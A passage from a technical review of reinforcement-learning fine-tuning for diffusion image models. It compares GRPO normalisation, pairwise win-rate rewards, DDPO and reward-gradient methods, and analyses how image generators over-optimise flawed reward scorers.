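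Here ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it. The subscript a marks the noise level used for adding noise, and d marks the level used for removing it, with α + β = 1 at each level. Raising both levels together increases variety and detail but lowers fidelity, so Yi and colleagues add noise at timestep 250 and remove it as if the timestep were 100.

If the network predicted the noise perfectly, the part left in the result would be

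$$\frac{\sqrt{\beta_a}-\sqrt{\beta_d}}{\sqrt{\alpha_d}}\,\epsilon.$$

This expression is zero when the two levels are equal, but Yi and colleagues found that scores still varied between seeds at equal levels, and varied more as both levels rose. Much of the variety must therefore come from how the network's prediction changes with the noise.

GDPO-SR trains on groups of six candidates, using a DPO loss that multiplies each candidate's denoising error by its group-relative advantage. On RealSR, averaged over 50 runs, training raised PSNR from 25.27 to 25.49 and MUSIQ from 68.85 to 69.21. The DP²O-SR version of C-SD2 scores higher on MUSIQ (73.24) but much lower on PSNR (22.39). GDPO-SR's starting model already scored over 25, so most of the PSNR gap existed before reinforcement learning.

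In *DNF-SR*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) give a one-step model both a noisy and a clean copy of the input, so that the noise can vary the result without destroying the content. They train it with a version of DiffusionNFT. Comparing predictions in the model's compressed space left visible grid patterns in the images, so they compare decoded images and their features instead.

How the candidates are varied also matters. Yi and colleagues tried varying GDPO-SR's candidates by changing either the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the text description steers generation, or the amount of added noise. Both raised most no-reference scores but worsened LPIPS from 0.269 to 0.278 and 0.287, respectively. Using fresh noise at a fixed strength improved LPIPS slightly, to 0.268. Turning up either setting tends to make a picture sharper but less faithful, so the two kinds of metric rank the candidates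 in opposite orders, as in the right-hand column of the three-candidate example. Fresh noise occasionally produces a candidate that is both sharper and more faithful, and training can then make such candidates more likely.

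## Pref-GRPO: when score differences within a group are noise

A text prompt leaves more room for variety than a blurred photograph, but a reward model may still give all the candidates for one prompt nearly the same score. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO then divides tiny, unreliable score differences by an equally tiny standard deviation, and so trains on them as if they were large. They call this an *illusory advantage* and consider it a root cause of reward hacking in text-to-image training. They replace the scores with comparisons between pairs of images.

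### Why tiny gaps produce full-sized updates

Let Δ_i be candidate i's reward minus the group mean, and σ the within-group reward spread. The advantage is Δ_i/σ. Without clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient from one group at the start of an update is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Delta_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid c).$$

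All candidates in the group share the same σ, so the factor 1/σ comes out in front. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the gradient is proportional to 1/σ. That would be true if the Δ_i stayed fixed while σ shrank, but σ is computed from the Δ_i and shrinks with them. The squared advantages in a group always average exactly 1:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Delta_i^2 = 1.$$

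A narrow spread therefore doesn't make the update larger than usual. The problem is that the update fails to get smaller.

For example, scores of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 have a standard deviation of 0.0224 and give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.3000, 0.3002, 0.3004 and 0.3006 have a standard deviation of 0.000224 and give exactly the same advantages, although the gaps between scores are a hundred times smaller.

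Suppose these are the images' true qualities, and the scorer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. In the first group, the advantages correlate with true quality at about 0.999. In the second group, the error is more than four times the true spread, and the correlation falls to about 0.22. Both groups have the same weight in training.

Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias does not. If the scorer adds 0.001 to darker pictures, this makes little difference in the first group but can decide the whole order in the second. Many groups like the second would steadily push the generator towards darker pictures. Without the division, groups with little spread would have little influence, because the policy gradient is a covariance with the reward.

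### Win rates in place of scores

Pref-GRPO shows a judge two candidates at a time and asks which is better. A candidate's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(y_i \succ y_j).$$

The indicator 1(y_i ≻ y_j) is 1 if the judge prefers y_i to y_j and 0 otherwise. The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a multimodal language model that reasons in writing before it chooses. The win rates then go into the usual advantage formula.

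In a group of four images, A, B, C and D, the judge prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D. The win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same four values as in the examples above.

When four images are ranked consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.373, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. Wang and colleagues count the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, but GRPO cancels it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Like scores, win rates exaggerate small differences between nearly tied images, and in some groups they do so more than scores.

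Suppose four images in a group score 0.90, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29. Their score-based advantages are 1.73, −0.54, −0.58 and −0.62, so training treats the last three images almost alike. If advantages are computed from win rates instead, those of the second and fourth images differ by 1.79, although their scores differ by only 0.02.

Pairwise comparison could still help in two ways. A judge that sees similar pictures side by side may order them more reliably than a scorer that rates each picture alone, as Wang and colleagues argue. Win rates also limit the advantage from an extreme score, so a picture that gets a very high score by exaggerating one feature gains less. In a group of eight, a single outlier can reach a score-based advantage of √7, or about 2.65, while first place in a consistent ranking gives only 1.53.

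A judge may be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If all three also beat D, they each have a win rate of 2/3 and D has 0. The advantages are then 0.58 for A, B and C, and −1.73 for D. The cycle therefore acts as a three-way tie, which is reasonable.

However, a judge that must always pick a winner cannot leave a group of eight images tied. The 28 comparisons give an average of 3.5 wins per image, and no image can win half a comparison, so some win rates must differ. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales those differences up to full size. If all eight images were identical, a deterministic scorer would give them equal scores and there would be no update, but under Pref-GRPO the judge's arbitrary choices would produce a full-sized update.

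A judge that slightly favours dark pictures can decide every close comparison for the darker one, giving the darkest picture a win rate of 1. *Pref-GRPO* describes win rates as robust to small biases, but its robustness test covers only random errors. The test reverses each outcome with probability 0.1, which changes an expected win rate from w to 0.1 + 0.8w and leaves the expected order of the candidates unchanged. With these reversals, the score on the main benchmark, described below, fell from 69.46 to 67.92.

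Real judges make more mistakes than that. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that UnifiedReward-Think chose correctly 72.3% of the time on one image-preference benchmark and 66.0% on another. Some of the errors may be systematic, such as a bias toward whichever picture comes first. The number of judge calls reported in *Pref-GRPO* implies that each pair is judged only once, so such a bias would not cancel out. Judging each pair in both orders would help, but it would double the number of calls.

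### Oversaturated and dark images

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with groups of eight images that shared their starting noise. They compared Pref-GRPO with Flow-GRPO runs that used scores from HPSv2, HPSv2 plus CLIP, or UnifiedReward.

Under HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160, when the images became severely oversaturated. Under UnifiedReward, the reward also rose while the images more gradually became unnaturally dark. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it. Sample images from Pref-GRPO are neither oversaturated nor unnaturally dark.

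The main test was UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model from Google, checks whether each picture meets its prompt's requirements. The table also gives results on GenEval and T2I-CompBench.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
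| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | – |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than the best score-based run. The largest gains were in rendering text (from 34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (from 32.05 to 44.09).

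The team that developed Pref-GRPO also built UniGenBench, and generated the training prompts with the same pipeline as the test prompts. The two sets don't overlap, but they share themes and types of requirement. All the runs in the comparison used these training prompts, so the similarity does not favour Pref-GRPO directly, though it may make any real gain look larger than it would on other benchmarks. On the two outside benchmarks, Pref-GRPO led by 3.25 and 1.65 points.

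Five people judged 400 individual requirements to check Gemini's verdicts. Gemini agreed with the majority in 83% of cases. That is reasonable for comparing averages over a whole benchmark, but Gemini's errors could still favour one kind of picture.

Most of the benchmark gain came with the new judge, not with the switch to win rates. In the run in the table's fifth row, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and counted the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. This raised UniGenBench by only 0.70 points, and replacing the scorer with the pairwise judge added another 5.14. On GenEval, win rates account for 0.85 of the 3.25 points gained.

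*Pref-GRPO* nevertheless calls the change of objective the key stabilising factor, because converting the scores to win rates made the drift towards darkness much weaker. The evidence for the weaker drift is a set of sample images. The paper may well be right about the drift, but reducing it doesn't show that the model follows prompts better.

The follow-up study also suggests that the choice of judge matters a great deal. It repeated the comparison on FLUX.1-dev with a different model as the UniGenBench evaluator. The original generator scored 59.39, compared with 60.87 after training with UnifiedReward and 68.89 after training with UnifiedReward-Think. Training with UnifiedReward-Flex, a newer judge that chooses its criteria to suit each prompt, gave 73.95. This setup also adds separate win rates for individual criteria, so the last gain does not come from better judgments alone. On GenEval,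 replacing UnifiedReward-Think with the newer judge raised the score only from 68.20 to 69.62.

Pref-GRPO also scored highest of all the runs on three image-quality metrics: PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic score. These scores are weak evidence that Pref-GRPO avoided reward hacking, because the HPSv2 run also beat the original model on all three (1.34 against 1.27 on ImageReward), even though Wang and colleagues describe its pictures as oversaturated.

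Comparing every pair in a group of G candidates takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight images and 120 for sixteen. With four groups per step and the judge running on four separate GPUs, scoring took 7 seconds per step for groups of eight and 22 seconds for groups of sixteen, compared with 3 and 5 seconds for UnifiedReward scores. Generating images takes much longer than scoring them, so the effect on total training time is modest. In the follow-up study, which used groups of nine, a full training step took 124 seconds with UnifiedReward-Think and 109 with UnifiedReward.

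### Does the division cause the drift?

The illusory-advantage argument assumes that training divides each group's rewards by that group's own standard deviation. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a paper on a reward that a generator computes from its own denoising errors, reports that Flow-GRPO's code subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch plus 0.0001.

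If the two groups of four scores in the first example make up a whole batch, the batch standard deviation is about 0.0217. Dividing by it gives a largest advantage of 1.38 in the group with gaps of 0.02, but only 0.014 in the group with gaps of 0.0002. Near-tied groups therefore have almost no influence, and the factor of 1/σ for each group does not apply in that form.

*Pref-GRPO* gives the per-group formula but names Flow-GRPO as the training method for its score-based runs. If those runs used batch-wide division, the illusory advantage cannot explain their drift.

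The experiment with converted scores also fits the explanation poorly. Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores keep the scorer's order, including its biases, and still turn near-ties into full-sized advantages. If amplified near-ties caused the dark images, the conversion should not have helped much, and with batch-wide division it should have made the drift worse, but the drift weakened. The conversion more likely helped by limiting extreme scores, so that an unusually dark picture with an unusually high score gets no more reward than any other winner.

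Reward hacking also occurs without any division by a group's spread, because a scorer with a consistent bias is enough to cause it. In the FinPercep-RM experiments, plain CLIP-IQA backfired as a reward under DPO and ReFL as well as GRPO. Dividing by a small spread can speed up the damage by giving that bias more weight, but nobody has shown how much of the drift it accounts for. The direct test would be to train on the same UnifiedReward scores with per-group division, batch-wide division and no division, and compare how dark the pictures become. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison. They argue that smaller advantages would only slow the drift, because training would still reward unreliable increases in the score. That is plausible, but it implies that the division is not the underlying cause.

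### Other ways to normalise

Some methods keep the scores and change the normaliser. For the same two groups of four scores, and the two-group batch, the largest advantage under each rule is:

| Rule | Gaps of 0.02 | Gaps of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| The same, but zero if the standard deviation is at most 0.00001 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Win rates from a consistent judge | 1.34 | 1.34 |
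| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.014 |
| No division | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

*Back2Struct* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that turns a picture of a diagram into editable vector-graphics code. It subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a near-tied group produces a small update. The drawback is that the size of the update then depends on the reward's scale, so a learning rate that suits one reward may be far too high or low for another.

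This is less of a problem for Back2Struct because its reward has a natural scale. The reward compares the rendered drawing with the original, giving 1 to a perfect match and 0 to a blank page or code that fails to render. An earlier version added a separate bonus for successful rendering, and the model learned to produce nearly empty drawings that always rendered, so Yan and colleagues changed the design. Better normalisation could not have fixed the earlier reward, because the wrong outputs scored highest.

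Another approach is to discard groups whose spread is too small. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that decides which part of a picture a frozen generator should fill in next. It sets every advantage in a group to zero if the group's standard deviation is 0.00001 or less, and otherwise divides by the standard deviation as usual. This prevents division by zero, but it discards only groups whose rewards are almost identical. The group with gaps of 0.0002 would be kept, because its spread is more than twenty times the limit.

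A useful threshold would have to reflect the scorer's own error. One could estimate that error by scoring copies of a picture with changes too small for people to notice, then ignore any group whose scores vary no more than those of the copies. This would reduce the effect of random errors, but a scorer's bias towards dark pictures could still create enough variation to pass the threshold.

VGPO, a method in the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues, takes the opposite approach, adding an absolute-value term to the normalisation so that the training signal does not vanish when a group's scores are similar. This helps if the whole group is clearly good or bad, but it also keeps training active in groups where the scorer can't tell the candidates apart.

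### Choosing which candidates to generate and keep

A developer can also change the composition of the groups. The abstract of Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SuperFlow*, describes a method that adapts group sizes to reward variance, and the paper's introduction promises more samples for high-variance prompts. Liu and colleagues repeat that description in their survey, but the formula for group size has the opposite effect. For each prompt c, SuperFlow keeps a running estimate v of the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes an uncertainty score:

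$$s(c) = \sqrt{v(1-v)}.$$

It sorts the prompts into bins by this score and assigns each prompt M − b + 1 images, where M is the maximum group size and b is the bin number. If M is 5 and there are five bins, the most uncertain prompts get one image and the least uncertain get five. A separate rule partly makes up for this by drawing uncertain prompts more often.

The score is also a doubtful measure of spread. For a right-or-wrong reward with average v, it equals the standard deviation, but for a continuous reward it may not. For example, if a prompt's candidates all receive a reward of 0.5, the prompt gets the highest possible uncertainty even though the spread is zero.

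SuperFlow subtracts the running estimate v instead of a group mean and normalises over the batch, so even a single image can have an advantage. It also weights each denoising step by its noise level, much as TempFlow-GRPO does. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the full method scored 0.841 on rendering text, against 0.725 for Flow-GRPO. Step weights alone scored 0.826 and variable group sizes alone scored 0.703, so the step weights account for almost all of the improvement on this task. Variable group sizes alone scored slightly higher than Flow-GRPO on GenEval (0.794 against 0.783) and PickScore (0.865 against 0.854, rescaled).

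Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Expand and Prune* that many candidates score close to their group's mean, which they call *reward clustering*. These candidates have advantages near zero, so they take as much computation as the others but contribute little to the update. Pref-GRPO addresses a different problem, which is that small score differences have too much influence.

If 20 of a group's 24 images score within 0.0001 of the mean and the other four score 0.001 away from it, the 20 contribute almost nothing, while the four get large advantages from a gap that may be scoring error.

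The proposed solution keeps the subset of candidates with the highest reward variance, in practice some of the best and some of the worst. Training on 12 images chosen this way from 24 gave a higher PickScore than training on all 24. Choosing 12 at random did not reduce the clustering. DP²O-SR similarly uses the best and worst restorations for its preference pairs.

Generating images only to discard them wastes computation, so the full method, Pro-GRPO, selects images during generation. It starts generating 48 images, then keeps 24 after five of the ten steps and 12 after seven. At each cut, it estimates the finished images by following the current velocity to the end in a single step, then scores the estimates. It finishes generating the remaining 12 images and uses them for the update.

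With PickScore as the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Pro-GRPO reached 24.01, compared with 23.32 for Flow-GRPO with groups of 24, and trained 1.26 times as fast. A lighter version that starts with 24 images reached 23.72 at 1.41 times the speed. GenEval, which was not part of the reward, rose only from 0.719 to 0.726. Cutting images too early reduced the gains, probably because early previews predict the finished picture less well. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, HPS was 0.391 with cuts at steps 30 and 40, and 0.373 with cuts at steps 10 and 20.

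Pro-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the remaining images' scores, so it does not solve the problem of unreliable score gaps. When the gaps are mostly scoring error, selecting the images with extreme scores favours those with the largest errors, so the method works best with a scorer that can distinguish the candidates.

The paper's title refers to maximising "trajectory diversity", but the method selects images using only their rewards. The 12 remaining images could be six near-copies of one high-scoring picture and six of one low-scoring picture. The metrics that Ge and colleagues report would not reveal this, because they score each image separately.

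## DDPO and DRaFT: policy gradients and reward gradients compared

GRPO and its pairwise variants use only a scorer's output. But most perceptual rewards are neural networks, so training can also use their gradients, which measure how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers established both approaches for diffusion models in 2023. DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization) learns from the scores of sampled images. ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning) and DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning) pass the scorer's gradient back into the generator.

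### DDPO: learning from scores alone

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as an action, a formulation that Flow-GRPO later took over. A standard diffusion sampler draws each step from a Gaussian distribution, so the probability of a step is easy to calculate. The simplest version of DDPO follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

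The reward r is used only as a number, so any program can supply it. A second version, which did slightly better, uses PPO's clipped ratio to make four updates from each round of 256 images. It needs a very small clipping limit, ε = 0.0001.

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards. Two use the size of the image file after JPEG compression, one favouring small files and the other large ones. The third is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear model on CLIP features fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The fourth uses a text-similarity metric to compare the prompt with a description of the image generated by LLaVA, a multimodal language model.

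DDPO also normalises rewards separately for each prompt, using a running mean and standard deviation of that prompt's past rewards. GRPO instead uses the statistics of a group of images from the current step. The compression tasks used 398 animal names as prompts, so in a round of 256 images most prompts got one image or none, too few for a group average. After 50,000 images, the history holds about 126 rewards per prompt. This works only if prompts recur often, and the running mean lags behind as the generator improves. GRPO's groups avoid both problems but require several images per prompt in every step.

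DDPO raised the reward further than reward-weighted regression, which retrains the generator on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss, weighting high-scoring images more heavily. In the LLaVA task, the prompts described animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original model failed every time on some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Black and colleagues note that such a prompt would probably never improve if trained alone, because every image fails and there is nothing to reinforce. The dolphin prompt improved because the generator learned from the other prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although no one had requested that style.

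The DDPO paper documents over-optimisation. Rewarding large file sizes eventually produced images of pure high-frequency noise. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number in the image, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA accepted these images as correct. In another experiment, which used ImageReward as the reward, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. DDPO had no KL penalty. Black and colleagues made their sample images with the last checkpoint before each model deteriorated, which they picked by hand.

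### ReFL and DRaFT: following the scorer's gradient

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced ReFL and a reward model, also called ImageReward. They found that after about 30 of 40 denoising steps, the model's scores for one-step predictions of the finished pictures could already separate good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished picture, scores it, and passes the gradient back through that single prediction. It also keeps training on ordinary captioned images to limit overfitting. On 466 prompts from real users, people preferred the result to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons.

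DRaFT, by Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, scores the finished picture and can pass the gradient back through the whole sampling process. If x_{t−1} = f_θ(x_t) is one sampling step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta r(x_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{x_0} r\; J_1 J_2\cdots J_{t-1}\;\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t)}{\partial\theta},\qquad J_s=\frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s}.$$

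The first factor measures how the score changes with each pixel. The matrices J propagate this sensitivity back through the later steps, and the last factor converts it into changes to the parameters. For the final step, t = 1, there are no J matrices.

Reward-gradient methods don't need to compare images within a group, because the gradient gives a direction of improvement for each image. If four candidates all score 0.4, GRPO makes no update, but the reward gradient can still improve each of them. These methods don't need a baseline either, since adding a constant to the reward does not change its derivative. Clark and colleagues used batches of only four images in their smaller experiments.

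DRaFT's main drawback is its memory use. Computing the gradient requires the network's internal activations from every sampling step, and DRaFT uses 50 steps. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only the input to each step and recomputing the activations when needed, which takes extra computation. DRaFT-K passes the gradient through only the last K steps, so K = 1 requires activations from just one step.

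Truncation also improved the results. These are average scores on HPSv2, the training reward, after 10,000 training steps:

| Method | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |

The likely reason is the product of J matrices. If each matrix enlarged the gradient by 10%, the contribution of the earliest of 50 steps would be over 100 times too large. Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode as K grows, and that clipping them helps long chains but does not close the gap. The truncated gradient is only part of the true gradient, but the network uses the same parameters at every step, so training on the last step also changes the earlier steps. Images changed substantially only when the trained parameters were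 active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

DRaFT-LV, the best version in the table, adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it in one step, and computes another reward gradient. Repeating this twice makes training about two times as fast as with DRaFT-1, with roughly 10% more computation.

Xu and colleagues reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable, which seems to contradict the result for DRaFT-1. The set-ups differ in several ways. For example, DRaFT trains small LoRA adapters, while ReFL fine-tunes the model in half precision. Neither paper isolates the cause of the conflicting results.

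Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. They used corrected DDPO results from its developers because the original aesthetic reward had a bug. The comparison covers 45 simple animal prompts and a differentiable reward, so it shows how much a gradient helps when one is available.

### What happened to diversity

When Clark and colleagues trained for longer on the aesthetic score, all the methods they compared first improved the images and then collapsed to very similar high-scoring ones. Neither DDPO nor DRaFT rewards variety, and DRaFT's use of the reward gradient only gets it to the best-scoring image sooner.

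Two attempts to restore variety failed. The first randomly switched off up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units during training, but the images collapsed anyway, possibly because the weakened scorers still gave the same image the highest score. The second added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, measured by pixel distance or LPIPS. A large weight on LPIPS made the images more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

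Clark and colleagues had more success in limiting overfitting to the reward. They trained on HPSv2, used PickScore to check for overfitting, and compared a KL penalty, early stopping, and shrinking the LoRA weights after training. Shrinking the weights worked best. It moves the generator part of the way back to the original model, and a developer can adjust the amount without retraining.

### Are reward gradients easier to game?

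According to Hong and colleagues' summary, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* hypothesised that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. The reasoning resembles the theory of adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. A gradient points in the direction that raises the score fastest, but people may see no improvement in that direction.

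Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixel values, and raising any one of them by 1 would change the score by 0.01, up for some pixels and down for others. Shifting every pixel by 0.001 in its favourable direction is invisible but raises the score by 0.1. A random shift of the same size typically changes the score by only 0.001. DDPO and GRPO use only the differences in score between random samples, so any one group would barely reveal this weakness, whereas a reward gradient gives the favourable direction for every pixel.

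But a small effect can accumulate. If both methods use the same random sampler, and neither clips, normalises or truncates anything, their average updates are identical, because both estimate the gradient of the same expected reward. The policy gradient is a much noisier estimate. Policy-gradient training should therefore find the same weaknesses eventually, unless it stops first.

There is evidence that reward gradients find adversarial examples quickly. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), ReFL raised ImageReward scores fast but produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. Clark and colleagues deliberately used DRaFT to make adversarial examples. They trained the generator so that a standard classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats, and the generator kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures.

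The DRaFT scores also look suspiciously high. After training on HPSv2, Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, scored 0.076 higher on HPSv2 than the newer SDXL 0.9. Before training, it had trailed SDXL by about a tenth of that. Training on HPSv2 raised the model's HPSv2 score by 0.084, while training on PickScore raised it by only 0.018. Some of that difference reflects what the two scorers measure, but much of the gain is specific to the scorer used as the reward.

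Generators also learn to game the reward in black-box training. One trained with DDPO learned the trick with written numbers without any gradient from LLaVA, and Hong and colleagues found hacking under every reward they tried on a generator trained by sampling. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO eventually produced grid-like artifacts that came and went during training. At roughly equal reward, Flow-GRPO's style had also drifted further than that of the paper's own method. The paper attributes this to Flow-GRPO's noisier updates, which change the generator at random on the way to a given score. If that is right, the noise that makes a scorer's weaknesses harder to find also does some damage to the generator.

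In the FinPercep-RM study, the closest thing to a controlled test, training on plain CLIP-IQA did similar damage under ReFL, DPO and GRPO. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that reward gradients exploit a flawed scorer faster than policy gradients, but it does not show that they do more damage at the same reward level.

The choice of steps may also explain some of the damage. ReFL and DRaFT-1 send gradients only through late steps, which mainly determine texture. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), training a reward-gradient method on late steps alone clearly increased reward hacking, probably because PickScore favours smooth images. Including early steps in training reduced it. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) likewise attributes hacking to applying one reward to all steps as if they were equally informative.

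### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), locate the weakness in the shape of the reward. They argue that a score is unreliable where it changes steeply, because a tiny change to the picture can then raise it without improving anything. Retraining the scorer to resist such changes would take a lot of labelled data and a larger model. Their method, RSA-FT, leaves the scorer alone and replaces its score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood:

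$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right).$$

Suppose one picture scores 0.50, but an invisible change would lower its score to 0.30, while another scores 0.40 and stays above 0.38 under any change of that size. The first picture has the higher original reward, but the second has the higher smoothed reward. In practice, training shifts each picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score and takes the gradient there. RSA-FT also makes a similar shift to the generator's parameters before producing the picture, which requires an extra gradient calculation. Both shifts are of size 0.01.

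As evidence for the theory, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked how sharp the reward was around the generated images. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations don't establish that sharpness causes the scores to decline, because they were computed over the course of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate. Kim and Sim also chose the one-step measure of sharpness because it correlated best.

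The results on the HPD test prompts, without and with RSA-FT, are:

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 1.452 |

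AlignProp and DRTune are two more reward-gradient methods. The last ImageReward figure is doubtful, because the paper's text gives it as 0.903.

RSA-FT improved every score, but the four methods in the table had shown little measurable reward hacking without it. Only AlignProp had lowered PickScore below the original model's, and none had lowered ImageReward. RSA-FT also raised the training reward, HPSv2, for every method, most of all for AlignProp, which had barely improved on the original model without it. The gains in PickScore and ImageReward could therefore come partly from more effective training rather than from reduced hacking. Comparing images at equal HPSv2 scores would separate the two effects.

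On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, plain ReFL and DRTune lowered PickScore slightly, from 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33 respectively. With RSA-FT, both scored 22.41, almost the same as the original model. In a study with 17 people, the RSA-FT versions won between 57% and 68% of comparisons on visual quality and prompt match, on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Kim and Sim call the study too small to be conclusive. The main experiments do not measure diversity.

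The theory also covers only some kinds of hacking. For a small ρ, the smoothed reward is approximately

$$\tilde r(x)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert,$$

so the method penalises steepness. In the example with 10,000 pixels, the slope is the same everywhere. The penalty is then a constant, and the shift in the picture leaves the gradient exactly as it was. A scorer that steadily favours saturated colours has a weakness of this kind. Smoothing removes narrow spikes in the score, but a broad bias survives it.

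### When each route is available

DDPO uses a policy gradient, which requires a sampler whose step probabilities can be computed but accepts a score from any source. To use a reward gradient, as DRaFT does, the developer must be able to differentiate through the scorer and have an unbroken path for the gradient from the score back to the generator's parameters.

Many useful rewards fail the second test. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) describes the GenEval reward as an average of partial credits for the separate requirements in a prompt. A count jumps from three to four, so it provides no gradient between those values. DDPO's LLaVA reward relies on a written description, which gradients can't pass through, and a commercial judge that returns only its answers provides no gradient either.

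Developers can sometimes replace a non-differentiable reward with a smooth one. Clark and colleagues used an object detector's confidence scores and the areas of its boxes to add strawberries to a bowl of fruit, and the number of strawberries kept rising during training. For compression, they rebuilt JPEG in differentiable form and rewarded a small difference between a picture and its compressed copy. That difference is related to file size but doesn't measure it directly. A substitute reward changes what the model is trained to optimize and has its own weaknesses.

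The generator can also rule out reward gradients, as StyleVAR's discrete tokens do. For such models, sampling is the natural route.

DDPO itself is now mostly of historical interest, but its policy-gradient approach has become more widely used than DRaFT's reward-gradient approach. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both build on DDPO's approach. Nahim and colleagues list a GenEval score of 0.97 for TempFlow-GRPO after 3,800 training steps and 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after 5,600. DRaFT could not use this reward directly.

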